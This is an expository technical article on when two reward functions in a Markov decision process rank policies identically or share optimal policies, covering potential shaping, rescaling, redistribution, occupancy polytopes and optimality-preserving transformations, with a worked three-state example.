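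*Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) makes a larger error. It credits Ng, Harada and Russell with showing that potentials are necessary and sufficient for preserving the optimal policies "of the original MDP", which is one particular decision process. Read literally, this is false, because the bonus of 1 for moving from A to B preserves the optimal policy of the three-state example as given but is not a potential difference.

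The original abstract includes the qualification that other transformations may give suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". Bahrpeyma's recent review similarly restricts the claim to cases "without further assumptions on the transition or reward structure". With this qualification, the claim is that potential shaping is the only fixed addition that preserves the optimal policies for every transition function and every base reward.

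### Two rewards that agree in every environment

Suppose instead that two known reward functions, R₁ and R₂, rank all policies the same way under every transition function. Must they differ only by potential shaping and positive rescaling? The theorem does not directly answer this question, because it applies to adding the difference R₂ − R₁ to every possible base reward, and here the only base reward is R₁.

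Skalse and Abate give a counterexample. Both of their reward functions are zero except when the agent takes action a₁ in state s₁. In that case, R₁ is 1 if the agent stays in s₁ and 0.5 if it moves to s₂. R₂ swaps these two values.

To see why the two agree under every T, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that a₁ leads from s₁ to s₁ and to s₂. Each time the agent takes a₁ in s₁, its expected reward is

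- p₁ + 0.5p₂ under R₁,
- 0.5p₁ + p₂ under R₂.

There are no other rewards, so a policy's expected return is the expected reward for taking a₁ in s₁ multiplied by the discounted expected number of times the policy does so. This count does not depend on the reward. The expected reward for taking a₁ in s₁ is positive under both R₁ and R₂, or zero under both if a₁ never leads to s₁ or s₂. If it is positive, R₁ and R₂ both rank policies by the discounted count. If it is zero, all policies tie. R₁ and R₂ therefore also have the same optimal policies in every environment.

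Yet no combination of shaping and rescaling turns R₁ into R₂. Suppose R₂ = λR₁ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some positive λ. Both rewards are zero for staying in s₂, which requires γΦ(s₂) = Φ(s₂), so Φ(s₂) = 0. Both are zero for moving from s₂ to s₁, which requires Φ(s₁) = 0. So R₂ = λR₁ on the two rewarded transitions, but the first requires λ = 0.5 and the second requires λ = 2.

The three-state example can reproduce this if only the gamble gives any reward. Let R₁ give 1 for landing in B and 0.5 for landing in C, and let R₂ give 0.5 for B and 1 for C. The direct route and the detour are worth 0 under both.

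| Chance that the gamble lands in B (otherwise C) | Gamble under R₁ | Gamble under R₂ | R₂ value divided by R₁ value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

In each row, R₂ has the same effect as R₁ multiplied by a positive constant. The constant is different in each row, so no single rescaling works for all environments. Any two positive numbers in place of 1 and 0.5 would give the same ranking.

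The agreement depends on there being only one rewarded action in one state. Suppose both reward functions also give a reward of 0.7 for the direct route. If the gamble lands in B with probability 0.9, it is the best action under R₁, with a value of 0.95, but under R₂ it has a value of only 0.55 and the direct route is better. With a second source of reward, the optimal policy depends on the size of the gamble's value as well as its sign, and that size depends on the environment.

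One could still define a rule that swaps the two numbers in reward functions with a single rewarded action in one state and leaves every other reward function alone. The rule is neither shaping nor rescaling, yet it would never change the ranking of policies in any environment. The 1999 abstract's claim that "any other transformation" may lead to suboptimal policies is therefore too broad if a transformation may treat each reward function differently. The claim is correct for adding a fixed F, the case the theorem covers.

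The classes that Gleave and colleagues build from shaping and rescaling are therefore too fine for some purposes. They put R₁ and R₂ in different classes, although the two rank policies identically in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor.

Skalse and Abate do not work out which pairs of rewards agree under every transition function, which they write would require a more careful analysis of what changing the transition function does. They do have an exact answer for a stricter comparison, which requires rewards to agree on all lotteries between trajectories. Only potential shaping and positive rescaling preserve this agreement. Some of those lotteries cannot arise from any policy in any environment, which is why the stricter comparison separates R₁ from R₂. They also consider the open question of limited use for their own subject, since the methods they study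 for learning rewards from behaviour cannot guarantee agreement even after a small change in the transition probabilities.

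## How do next-state rewards and changed transition probabilities affect equivalence?

A designer who knows the transition probabilities can change a reward in many ways besides potential shaping without changing the optimal policy, if the reward can depend on the next state. In the three-state example, the gamble leads to B or C with probability 0.5 each and gives a reward of 0 in both cases. Suppose the reward is instead 10 for landing in B and −10 for landing in C. The average is still 0, so the gamble is still worth 0.9 and the detour is still the best action. This change is not potential shaping, because the detour also leads from A to B but its reward is unchanged. The new rewards average 0 only when B and C are equally likely, so the best action may change if the probabilities do.

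### Rewards on states, on state-action pairs and on transitions

Of the three forms a reward can take, R(s), R(s, a) and R(s, a, s′), each includes the narrower ones as special cases.

State rewards are the least expressive. Suppose the agent in the three-state example receives r_A when it leaves A, r_B when it leaves B, and nothing in C. Then the direct route is worth r_A, the detour r_A + 0.9r_B, and the gamble r_A + 0.45r_B, so the gamble's value is always halfway between the other two. If r_B is positive, the detour is the best action, as it should be, but the gamble is worth more than the direct route, whereas under the original reward it is worth less. If r_B is negative, the gamble is worth less than the direct route, but the detour is the worst of the three actions.

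State-action rewards can express the original reward, which is the same for both outcomes of the gamble. For a given T, any transition reward can also be replaced by its average over next states, which is a state-action reward. For example, rewards of 10 and −10 average to 0, the original reward, only when the two outcomes are equally likely.

Adding states gives a replacement that works for every T. Skalse and colleagues mention the textbook result that a process with transition rewards has an equivalent process with simpler rewards and some auxiliary states. One way to build it puts a halfway state on each transition, such as "has gambled and is about to land in B", and pays the transition's reward there. Each step then becomes two half-steps, each with a discount factor of √0.9, about 0.949, and the designer divides the rewards by 0.949 to make up for the half-step of delay. The reward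 now depends only on the state, because the state records what happened. The new model is larger. The three-state example has 5 state-action pairs with 3 possible next states each, so it could need up to 15 extra states.

### Why redistribution never changes Q

Two rewards differ by redistribution over successor states, under a given T, if they have the same average for every state and action:

E[R₁(s, a, s′)] = E[R₂(s, a, s′)]

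The designer may raise the reward for one next state and lower it for another, as long as the changes cancel when weighted by the states' probabilities. If B and C are equally likely, raising the reward for landing in B by 10 requires lowering the reward for landing in C by 10. If the probabilities were 0.2 for B and 0.8 for C, the reward for C would need to fall by only 2.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards have the same Q exactly when they differ by redistribution. To see this, rearrange the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

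E[R(s, a, s′)] = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]

Only one function Q satisfies this equation for all states and actions, so the average rewards determine Q. Conversely, Q determines V, since V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy takes in s, and the equation then gives the average rewards. The same argument works for Q⋆.

In the example, the average reward of the gamble must be 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0. Any pair of payments that averages to 0 meets this condition, so we can't tell from Q which pair the designer chose.

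Since Q stays the same, so do V, the advantages and the ranking of policies, but the returns of individual trajectories change. With the added rewards of 10 and −10, an agent that gambles and lands in B collects 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8 instead of 1.8, and one that lands in C collects −10 instead of 0. Potential shaping, by contrast, shifts Q and the return of every trajectory from a given state by the same amount. A risk-averse agent could therefore respond to a redistribution, although an agent that maximises expected return does not. Skalse and colleagues leave risk-sensitive agents to future work.

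Redistribution and potential shaping overlap only in the trivial change that leaves the reward as it is. For a potential difference to average to 0 everywhere, Φ(s) would have to equal γE[Φ(s′)] for every state and action. The largest absolute value of Φ would then be at most γ times itself, so with γ below 1, Φ must be 0 everywhere. Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that these two transformations, together with positive rescaling, account for every change that preserves the ranking of policies in one known environment.

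### Rewards for transitions that never happen

The direct route never leads to B, so a reward for taking it and landing in B has a weight of 0 in the average. The designer can set that reward to a million without changing the average. Skalse and colleagues count such changes as redistribution.

A transition reward for the three-state example consists of 15 numbers, one for each state-action pair and next state. Redistribution fixes only the average for each of the 5 state-action pairs, so the designer can choose 10 numbers freely. Potential shaping allows at most three free choices, one per state.

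An impossible transition is different from an unreachable one. If the agent always started in B, it would never visit A, so no policy's expected return would depend on the rewards at A, though Q at A still would. Changing the average reward of the direct route would therefore preserve the ranking of policies without being a redistribution. Skalse and Abate avoid this complication by assuming that the agent can reach every state.

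### State-action rewards and shaping with an average

If rewards depend only on s and a, the average of the reward over next states is the reward itself. Redistributing reward across next states while preserving that average therefore cannot change the reward, and Q determines the reward exactly when T and the policy are known.

Potential shaping is also much more restricted, because γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) usually depends on s′. If the shaped reward has to be the same for every next state, including impossible ones, only constant potentials qualify, and they just shift the reward by a constant. If only possible transitions count, more potentials qualify. In a deterministic environment all of them do, as Skalse and colleagues note, because the action already determines the next state. In the three-state example, the gamble can lead to B or C, so B and C must have equal potentials. C is terminal and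 has potential 0, so B's potential must also be 0, and only A's can vary.

A designer who knows T can get the other potentials back by averaging:

R(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

Skalse and Abate describe this as shaping followed by redistribution. Shaping makes the reward depend on s′, and redistribution then spreads the result evenly over the next states, so the reward again depends only on the state and action. Either step alone would usually turn a state-action reward into one that depends on s′.

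With Φ(B) = −10 and the other potentials at 0, the averaged reward is 1 for the direct route, −9 for the detour, −4.5 for the gamble and 12 for moving from B to C. The gamble is still worth −4.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 12 = 0.9. Its averaged reward of −4.5 is 0.9 × 0.5 × (−10), so that reward now depends on the gamble's probabilities.

### Changing the gamble's odds

If the gamble's chance of reaching B rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and nothing else changes, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 2 = 1.08 under the original reward, still less than the detour's 1.8. The table gives the gamble's value under four rewards that were equivalent when that chance was 0.5. Under all four, the direct route is still worth 1 and the detour 1.8.

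| Reward | Chance of B 0.4 | Chance of B 0.5 | Chance of B 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.72 | 0.9 | 1.08 |
| Gamble pays 10 for B and −10 for C | −1.28 | 0.9 | 3.08 |
| Shaping with Φ(B) = −10, written on transitions | 0.72 | 0.9 | 1.08 |
| Shaping with Φ(B) = −10, averaged at even odds | −0.18 | 0.9 | 1.98 |

When the chance of receiving 10 is 0.6, the rewards of 10 and −10 no longer cancel. They average 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, which raises the gamble's value from 1.08 to 3.08 and makes it the best action. It is best whenever that chance is above about 0.541.

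Shaping defined on transitions still leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The agent loses 9 whenever the gamble takes it to B, so it now loses 5.4 on average. It later earns 0.9 × 0.6 × 12 = 6.48 on average, instead of the 1.08 it would have earned without shaping. The extra 5.4 cancels the loss, and the two would cancel for any probability of reaching B.

The averaged version still charges 4.5 for the gamble, a price that was right only at even odds. The agent regains 6.48 but pays 4.5, so the gamble is worth 1.98 and beats the detour. In general, if a designer averages a potential under an old transition function T₁ and the agent acts under a new one, T₂, the expected reward of an action is off by

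γ(E₁[Φ(s′)] − E₂[Φ(s′)]),

where E₁ and E₂ are the averages under T₁ and T₂. For the gamble this is 0.9 × (−5 + 6) = 0.9, the difference between 1.98 and 1.08.

A stored table of averaged rewards goes out of date when T changes, but recomputing the averages with the new transition probabilities removes the error. The error never arises if the program adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for the actual next state after each transition, because next states then occur with the correct frequencies.

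### A redistributed reward can take any average value

Payments other than 10 and −10 could have given the gamble any value. Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in every environment. For any reward R₁, any two transition functions T₁ and T₂, and any table of target numbers L(s, a), some redistribution of R₁ under T₁ has an average reward of exactly L(s, a) under T₂ at every state and action where T₁ and T₂ differ.

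The proof solves two linear equations for each such state and action. For the gamble, let x be the reward for landing in B and y the reward for landing in C:

0.5x + 0.5y = 0
0.6x + 0.4y = L

The first equation keeps the old average, and the second sets the new one. They give y = −x and x = 5L, so L = 2 requires rewards of x = 10 and y = −10. The two equations always have a solution because neither row of probabilities can be a multiple of the other when the rows differ and each sums to 1.

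If T₂ differs from T₁ at every state and action, the redistributed reward can have any average at each of them under T₂, and therefore any optimal policies. Even if T₂ and T₁ differ at only one state and action, the designer can make the average reward there so high that the action becomes the best one in its state, or so low that no optimal policy uses it, as long as there are at least two actions.

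Redistribution under T₁ leaves some quantities unchanged, such as Q, the ranking of policies and the set of optimal policies. In their 2024 article, Skalse and Abate state that if T₂ differs from T₁ anywhere, then for any such quantity there are two rewards that agree on it under T₁ but have different optimal policies under T₂.

A second theorem in the article shows how different such rewards can be, using a distance that runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way. For any reward, the rewards that share its value of the chosen quantity under T₁ include pairs whose distance under T₂ is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. The problem is therefore not limited to unusual rewards.

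Larger rewards in the three-state example show how this happens. Suppose one reward function gives 1,000 for landing in B and −1,000 for landing in C, and another reverses the signs. When B and C are equally likely, the gamble is worth 0.9 under both. When the chance of landing in B is 0.6, the gamble is worth 201.08 under the first and −198.92 under the second. The first then ranks policies almost entirely by how often they gamble, and the second ranks them in nearly the opposite order.

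Using the wrong transition function for part of a calculation causes the same problem. Suppose someone computes Q from a reward under T₂, then finds a reward that has this Q under T₁. Skalse and Abate's results imply that the two rewards may have different optimal policies in any environment T₃, including T₁ and T₂. This is because T₃ can match at most one of T₁ and T₂, so redistribution under the other can change which policies are optimal in T₃.

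### Why a small change in the odds can matter

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their result may seem surprising, since one might expect rewards that are equivalent under T₁ to remain nearly equivalent under a very similar T₂. That is true of any two particular rewards. If two rewards differ by redistribution, their difference D averages 0 under T₁. Under T₂, its average for a given action is at most the gap between the largest and smallest values of D, times the total probability moved between next states. For the payments of 10 and −10, the gap is 20 and the probability moved is 0.1, so the limit is 2, which is exactly what the gamble gained. If the chance of B had risen only to 0.501, the gamble would have gained 0.02.

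The theorems cover every reward function in a class, with no limit on how much reward is redistributed. So however small a change in T is, some reward function in the class redistributes enough to make that change matter. A designer who can bound both the amount redistributed and the error in T can bound the resulting damage.

That bound applies to a single step, and many small errors can add up over loops. In one example grid world, a move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.99. For moves between two particular neighbouring cells, some distance from the goal, the designer adds 1 to the reward when the move succeeds and subtracts 9 when it fails. These changes average 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so the expected rewards and the optimal policies stay the same.

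If the chance of slipping is really 0.05, each attempt earns 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 on average. An agent that moves back and forth between the two cells forever collects 50, far more than the goal's reward. Even if the chance is 0.099 instead of 0.1, each attempt earns 0.01 and the loop is worth 1. The goal is worth less than that to an agent two or more moves away, because discounting shrinks its reward. So an error of a tenth of a percentage point in T is enough to make the agent loop, like the bicycle that rode in circles.

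A reward on an impossible transition can do more damage in a single step if that transition becomes possible. Suppose the designer sets the reward for taking the direct route and landing in B to a million. This has no effect while the transition is impossible, but if the direct route starts to lead to B once in a thousand tries, its value rises from 1 to about 1,001.

### How restricting the form of rewards helps

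Skalse and Abate's theorems rely on rewards that depend on the next state. State-action rewards allow no redistribution, so the two equations for x and y lose their free unknown and the theorems no longer apply. Using state-action rewards helps only if all the rewards being compared have that form. If one of them depends on the next state, replacing it with its average makes the result specific to one transition function T.

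A change in T can break equivalence even between state-action rewards, as it did for the averaged shaping in the table. A designer can still give the gamble any value at odds of 0.6 by varying Φ(B), since the gamble's error is −0.09 × Φ(B). But averaged shaping uses one potential for every action, whereas redistribution could set each action's error independently. Suppose the direct route also begins to lead to B with probability 0.1. With Φ(B) = −10, the error adds 0.9 to both the direct route and the gamble, so the gap between them stays correct, but both gain relative to the detour.

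State rewards are even more restricted. In the three-state example, all state rewards with a positive r_B rank policies by the chance of reaching B, and their rankings still match when the gamble's odds change, as long as no action leads back to A. But no state reward can reproduce the original order, with the detour first, the direct route second and the gamble last.

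## Which rewards rank all policies the same way in a fixed environment?

If the transition function T and the discount factor γ are fixed, two rewards R₁ and R₂ rank all policies the same way if and only if

R₂(s, a, s′) = λR₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + D(s, a, s′)

for some constant λ above 0, some potential Φ, and some D that averages 0 over the next states of every state and action. Here λ is a positive rescaling, the Φ terms are potential shaping, and D is a redistribution over successor states. Skalse and Abate presented the theorem as a new result in 2023, and their 2024 article contains a full proof. Applying the three transformations several times, in any order, always gives a reward of this form.

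### When the theorem holds

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a γ strictly between 0 and 1, and an agent that can reach every state from where it starts. Skalse and Abate describe the last condition as mainly a convenience, since one can delete unreachable states from the model.

One half of the theorem is quick to prove and does not need reachability. D adds nothing to any policy's expected return, shaping subtracts the same number from every return, and rescaling multiplies every return by λ. So J₂ = λJ₁ + b for some constant b, and the policies keep the same order.

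The theorem also explains why two rewards that rank all policies the same way for one starting distribution do so for every other, as long as the agent can reach every state from the original distribution. Under that condition, the two rewards satisfy the formula. The formula does not depend on the starting distribution, so it guarantees the same ranking whichever distribution is used.

### Policies as points of a polytope

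The other half of the proof is geometric and relies on expected return being linear in the occupancy measure. In the three-state example, the reward in C is always 0, so we can leave out the transition from C to C. Five possible transitions remain, so an occupancy measure and a reward are each a list of five numbers.

| Transition | Occupancy, direct | Occupancy, detour | Occupancy, gamble | Original reward |
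|---|---|---|---|---|
| direct, A to C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| detour, A to B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| gamble, lands in B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| gamble, lands in C | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| move on, B to C | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 2 |

Multiplying a policy's column by the reward column, row by row, and adding up gives the familiar values of 1, 1.8 and 0.9.

Each occupancy column is a point in five-dimensional space. Policies that randomise at A lie between these points. For example, choosing the detour or the gamble with equal probability gives the midpoint of their columns. Together the policies fill a triangle with the three columns as its corners.

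In any finite environment, the occupancy measures form a convex polytope, which is the counterpart of a polygon in any number of dimensions. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, credit Kallenberg (1994) with the system of linear equations that defines it. For the three-state example there are three equations, which the five non-negative counts must satisfy:

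- direct + detour + gamble to B + gamble to C = 1, because the agent leaves A exactly once.
- gamble to B − gamble to C = 0, because the odds are even.
- move on − 0.9 × (detour + gamble to B) = 0, because the agent leaves B one step after entering it.

Three equations on five numbers leave two dimensions, which is why the polytope is a flat triangle.

Every solution belongs to some policy. For a setting with a fixed number of steps, *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) recovers that policy by dividing the count of each action in a state by the total count for that state. The average of two solutions is also a solution, so it belongs to a policy too, and the set of solutions is convex.

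*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the corners of the polytope are the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies. Suppose a deterministic policy's point lay between two others. An average of two counts is 0 only if both counts are 0, so both other policies would have a count of 0 wherever the deterministic policy does. All three policies would then have the same occupancy measure, so their points would coincide. Conversely, each corner is the only best point for some reward. Every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so each corner must be the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy.

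Policies with the same occupancy measure differ only in states that the agent never reaches. *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (2026) treats them as one policy because they have the same expected loss.

### Each equation corresponds to a harmless change of reward

The coefficients in each of the three equations can themselves serve as a reward:

- The first equation gives a reward of 1 for every step out of A. This is potential shaping with Φ(A) = −1.
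- The second gives 1 when the gamble lands in B and −1 when it lands in C. This is a redistribution.
- The third gives −0.9 for entering B and 1 for leaving it. This is potential shaping with Φ(B) = −1.

Every policy earns the same total from such a reward, because the equation holds for every policy. The total is 1 for the first reward and 0 for the other two.

The same match exists in every environment. Each state has one equation that balances the agent's arrivals and departures, and its coefficients are potential shaping with a potential that is nonzero only at that state. The remaining equations split each action's count among the next states according to the probabilities in T, and their coefficients are redistributions.

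We can split any reward into a part parallel to the polytope and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part gives every policy the same total, so only the parallel part affects the ranking. Since the perpendicular part is a combination of the equations' coefficients, it consists of potential shaping and redistribution. For the original reward the split looks like this:

| | Original reward | Parallel part | Perpendicular part |
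|---|---|---|---|
| direct, A to C | 1 | −0.035 | 1.035 |
| detour, A to B | 0 | 0.535 | −0.535 |
| gamble, lands in B | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| gamble, lands in C | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| move on, B to C | 2 | 0.256 | 1.744 |
| **Return of direct** | 1 | −0.035 | 1.035 |
| **Return of detour** | 1.8 | 0.765 | 1.035 |
| **Return of gamble** | 0.9 | −0.135 | 1.035 |

The perpendicular part adds 1.035 to the value of every policy, so all differences in value between policies come from the parallel part, including the detour's 0.8 advantage over the direct route. For processes that eventually stop, as this one does at C, *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) derives the subspaces parallel to the faces of the occupancy set using only the model's parameters.

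Reachability matters here because the polytope must have as many dimensions as the equations allow. If the agent always started in B, all its counts at A would be 0 and the triangle would shrink to a point.

Skalse and Abate rule this out by looking at policies that give every action a positive probability. With S states and A actions, such a policy has S·(A−1) free numbers, because the A probabilities in each state must sum to 1. Small changes in the policy make small changes in the occupancy measure, and since the agent visits every state, one can recover the policy from the measure. A theorem of topology called invariance of domain then implies that the occupancy measures fill a region with S·(A−1) dimensions.

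### From the same ranking to the formula

Under the original reward, the direct route has an expected return of 1, the detour 1.8, and the gamble 0.9. The direct route therefore ties with a policy that takes the detour with probability 1/9 and gambles with probability 8/9, since 1.8/9 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. These two policies must also tie under any other reward that ranks all policies the same way, so the direct route's return must always lie one ninth of the way from the gamble's return to the detour's.

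The same reasoning works for any policy in any environment, because every policy ties with some mixture of the best and worst policies. Their returns under R₂ therefore determine the returns of all the others, and J₂ = λJ₁ + b. The constant λ is positive because the best policy still has a higher return than the worst. If all policies tie under R₁, they also tie under R₂, and any positive λ works.

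The reward R₂ − λR₁ gives every policy the same return b, so it is perpendicular to the polytope and must be a combination of shaping and redistribution, which completes the proof.

For example, a reward that looks nothing like the original might give 5 for the direct route, 12 for the detour, 8 or 7 for a gamble that lands in B or C respectively, and −6 for moving on from B. The direct route is then worth 5, the detour 12 − 0.9 × 6 = 6.6, and the gamble 7.5 − 0.45 × 6 = 4.8.

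The detour's return exceeds the gamble's by 1.8 under the new reward and by 0.9 under the original, so λ = 2. The detour's returns then give b = 6.6 − 2 × 1.8 = 3, and the direct route's return fits, since 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. Subtracting twice the original reward from the new one leaves 3 for the direct route, 12 for the detour, 8 and 7 for the gamble's two outcomes, and −10 for leaving B. The −10 gives Φ(B) = 10, and the 3 gives Φ(A) = −3. Shaping with this potential adds 0.9 × 10 + 3 = 12 for the detour, which matches, and 12 or 3 for the gamble. The gamble's actual 8 and 7 have the same average, so a redistribution accounts for the difference.

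Every policy gets a return of 3 from the remainder of 3, 12, 8, 7 and −10, so a designer could add it to any base reward in this environment without changing the ranking. Jenner and colleagues prove that an added reward preserves the ranking for every base reward exactly when all policies are optimal under the added reward alone. They also prove that the condition is the same if the added reward only has to preserve the optimal policies for every base reward.

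The theorem also assumes that the agent maximizes only expected return. Milosevic and Scherf study objectives that are not linear in the occupancy measure, such as those that encourage exploration or diverse behaviour. Suppose a designer adds a variety bonus of 1 for an even coin toss and 0 for a fixed choice. Under the original reward, tossing a coin between the detour and the direct route scores 1.4 + 1 = 2.4 and beats the detour's 1.8. If the designer multiplies the reward by 10 but leaves the bonus unchanged, the coin toss scores 15 and loses to the detour's 18. Shaping and redistribution still preserve the ranking because they add the same constant to every policy's score.

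### Counting dimensions

A reward function has one number for each transition, or S·A·S in all. Redistribution can change all but one of the S numbers for each state-action pair, which takes up S·A·(S−1) dimensions. Shaping takes up S more, one for each state's potential. What remains is

S·A·S − S·A·(S−1) − S = S·(A−1),

the number of dimensions of the polytope.

| | Any environment | Grid with 100 cells and 4 actions | Three-state example, possible transitions only |
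|---|---|---|---|
| Reward entries | S·A·S | 40,000 | 5 |
| Redistribution | S·A·(S−1) | 39,600 | 1 |
| Potential shaping | S | 100 | 2 |
| Left over | S·(A−1) | 300 | 2 |

In the last column, only the gamble has two possible next states, so redistribution has one dimension. Shaping has two dimensions because C is terminal and its potential must be 0. Subtracting 10 for redistribution and 3 for shaping from the full 15 entries also leaves 2.

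Nearly all the degrees of freedom in the grid's reward function therefore have no effect on the ranking, mostly because the reward can depend on the next state. A state-action reward for the same grid has only 400 degrees of freedom. Averaged shaping accounts for 100 of them, which leaves 300.

The subtraction is correct only if shaping and redistribution have no nonzero change in common, since otherwise we would count some dimensions twice. The previous section showed that this condition holds for any γ below 1.

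At γ = 1, a reward change can be both potential shaping and a redistribution. Suppose a state's only action leads to one of two terminal states, "win" and "lose", with equal probability. Potentials of 1 for win, 0 for lose and 0.5 for the first state add 0.5 to the reward for winning and subtract 0.5 from the reward for losing. This potential shaping is also a redistribution because the changes average 0. Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper allowed γ = 1 in its general setup, but their 2024 article excludes it.

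### Each class is a ray

Two numbers remain in the three-state example. We can take them to be the returns of the detour and the gamble, each minus the direct route's return. Each reward then corresponds to a point in a plane.

| Reward | Detour minus direct | Gamble minus direct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Original, shaped with Φ(B) = −10 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Original, but the gamble pays 10 for B and −10 for C | 0.8 | −0.1 |
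| 5, 12, 8, 7 and −6 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| Original, but the direct route pays 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| ±1 reward | 2.9 | 0.45 |

Shaping and redistribution leave a reward's position unchanged, and positive rescaling moves it along a ray from the origin. So each class of order-equivalent rewards is one such ray, except the class under which all policies tie, which is the origin. The first four rewards in the table share a ray, and the last two each lie on a separate ray. Rewards that depend only on the state always put the gamble halfway between the other two actions, so they can lie only on two opposite rays or at the origin.

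With more states or actions, the plane becomes a space of S·(A−1) dimensions, but the classes are still rays. Skalse and Abate project rewards onto the subspace parallel to the polytope, which removes the constant b. With that projection, the angle between two projected rewards is 0 exactly when their rankings agree. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) state the same result in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, but they project onto the span of the occupancy measures, which has one dimension too many and keeps b. In the three-state example, adding 1 to the reward for every step out of A would change their angle but not the ranking.

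If the ranking left out policies that randomise, the classes would be much wider. Every reward with a positive first number and a negative second number ranks the three pure choices in the order detour, direct, gamble, and such rewards fill a quarter of the plane. Requiring only that the detour remain the single best action allows an even larger region, and optimality-preserving transformations use this freedom.

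## Which rewards have the same optimal policies in a fixed environment?

A designer who knows T and γ, and wants to keep only the optimal policies, can choose a new optimal value for every state and then fit the rewards to those values. Call the chosen function ψ (psi). For each state s and action a, the designer computes

ψ(s) − γE[ψ(s′)],

where E averages over the next states of that action. An action that was optimal before the change gets exactly this expected reward. Any other action gets any smaller expected reward, however much smaller.

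Skalse and colleagues introduced this kind of change as an optimality-preserving transformation. Their definition puts both rules into one condition on the new reward R₂:

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is optimal in s under the old reward R₁. They proved in 2023 that R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal policies if and only if some ψ satisfies this condition. Skalse and Abate restate the theorem in their 2024 article and describe ψ as "an arbitrary new value function".

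In the three-state example, ψ(C) must be 0 because the reward in C is always 0. The designer can choose any values for ψ(A) and ψ(B). Suppose they are 5 and −10.

| Action | ψ(s) − γE[ψ(s′)] | Expected reward the designer may give |
|---|---|---|
| direct, from A | 5 | anything below 5 |
| detour, from A | 5 + 9 = 14 | exactly 14 |
| gamble, from A | 5 + 4.5 = 9.5 | anything below 9.5 |
| move on, from B | −10 | exactly −10 |

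If the reward is 4 for the direct route and 0 for the gamble, then at A the direct route is worth 4, the detour 14 − 9 = 5, and the gamble 0 − 4.5 = −4.5. The detour is still the only optimal action, and its value is 5, as chosen.

### Why the condition is exact

The proof rests on the Bellman optimality equation, which the optimal values of any reward satisfy:

V⋆(s) = max E[R(s, a, s′) + γV⋆(s′)],

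where the maximum runs over the actions.

Suppose R₂ and ψ meet the condition. Every state has at least one action that is optimal under R₁, and for that action E[R₂ + γψ(s′)] equals ψ(s). No action gives a larger value, so ψ(s) is the maximum over the actions, and ψ solves the Bellman optimality equation for R₂. The equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so ψ is the optimal value function of R₂. The optimal actions under R₂ are therefore the ones that reach the maximum, and by the condition these are the optimal actions under R₁.

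For the other direction, suppose the two rewards have the same optimal actions in every state, and let ψ be the optimal value function of R₂. The condition then follows directly from the Bellman optimality equation for R₂.

We can also write the condition as a formula for the new expected rewards:

E[R₂(s, a, s′)] = ψ(s) − γE[ψ(s′)] − g(s, a)

The gap g(s, a) is how much the agent loses by taking action a once in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It is 0 for optimal actions and positive for the others. The two terms in ψ are potential shaping with the potential −ψ, averaged over next states. So apart from shaping and redistribution, an optimality-preserving transformation changes only the gaps, and it may change each positive gap independently of the others. A transformation that preserves the whole ranking of policies must multiply all the gaps by the same number.

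### A reward with the same optimum and very different values

The original gaps at A are 0.8 for the direct route and 0.9 for the gamble. The designer can increase the direct route's gap to almost a million and leave the gamble's near 1.

| | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| direct, A to C | 1 | −1,000,000 |
| detour, A to B | 0 | 350 |
| gamble, either outcome | 0 | 124 |
| move on, B to C | 2 | −500 |
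| **Value of direct** | 1 | −1,000,000 |
| **Value of detour** | 1.8 | 350 − 450 = −100 |
| **Value of gamble** | 0.9 | 124 − 225 = −101 |

An agent that maximises either reward takes the detour, but the two rewards rank some suboptimal agents differently. An agent that takes the detour 99 times in 100 and the direct route otherwise earns 1.792 on average under the original reward, which is nearly the maximum and about twice the 0.9 earned by an agent that always gambles. Under the new reward it earns about −10,099, far less than the agent that always gambles, so anyone who used the new reward to choose between the two would pick the worse one.

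### The seven classes of the example

At A, any of the seven non-empty sets of the three actions can be the set of optimal actions. There is only one action at B and at C, so the rewards fall into seven optimum-equivalence classes. Changing two values in the original reward is enough to produce a reward in any of these classes.

| Optimal at A | Direct pays | Gamble pays, either outcome | Values of direct, detour, gamble |
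|---|---|---|---|
| detour | 1 | 0 | 1, 1.8, 0.9 |
| direct | 3 | 0 | 3, 1.8, 0.9 |
| gamble | 1 | 2 | 1, 1.8, 2.9 |
| detour and direct | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8, 1.8, 0.9 |
| detour and gamble | 1 | 0.9 | 1, 1.8, 1.8 |
| direct and gamble | 3 | 2.1 | 3, 1.8, 3 |
| all three | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.8, 1.8, 1.8 |

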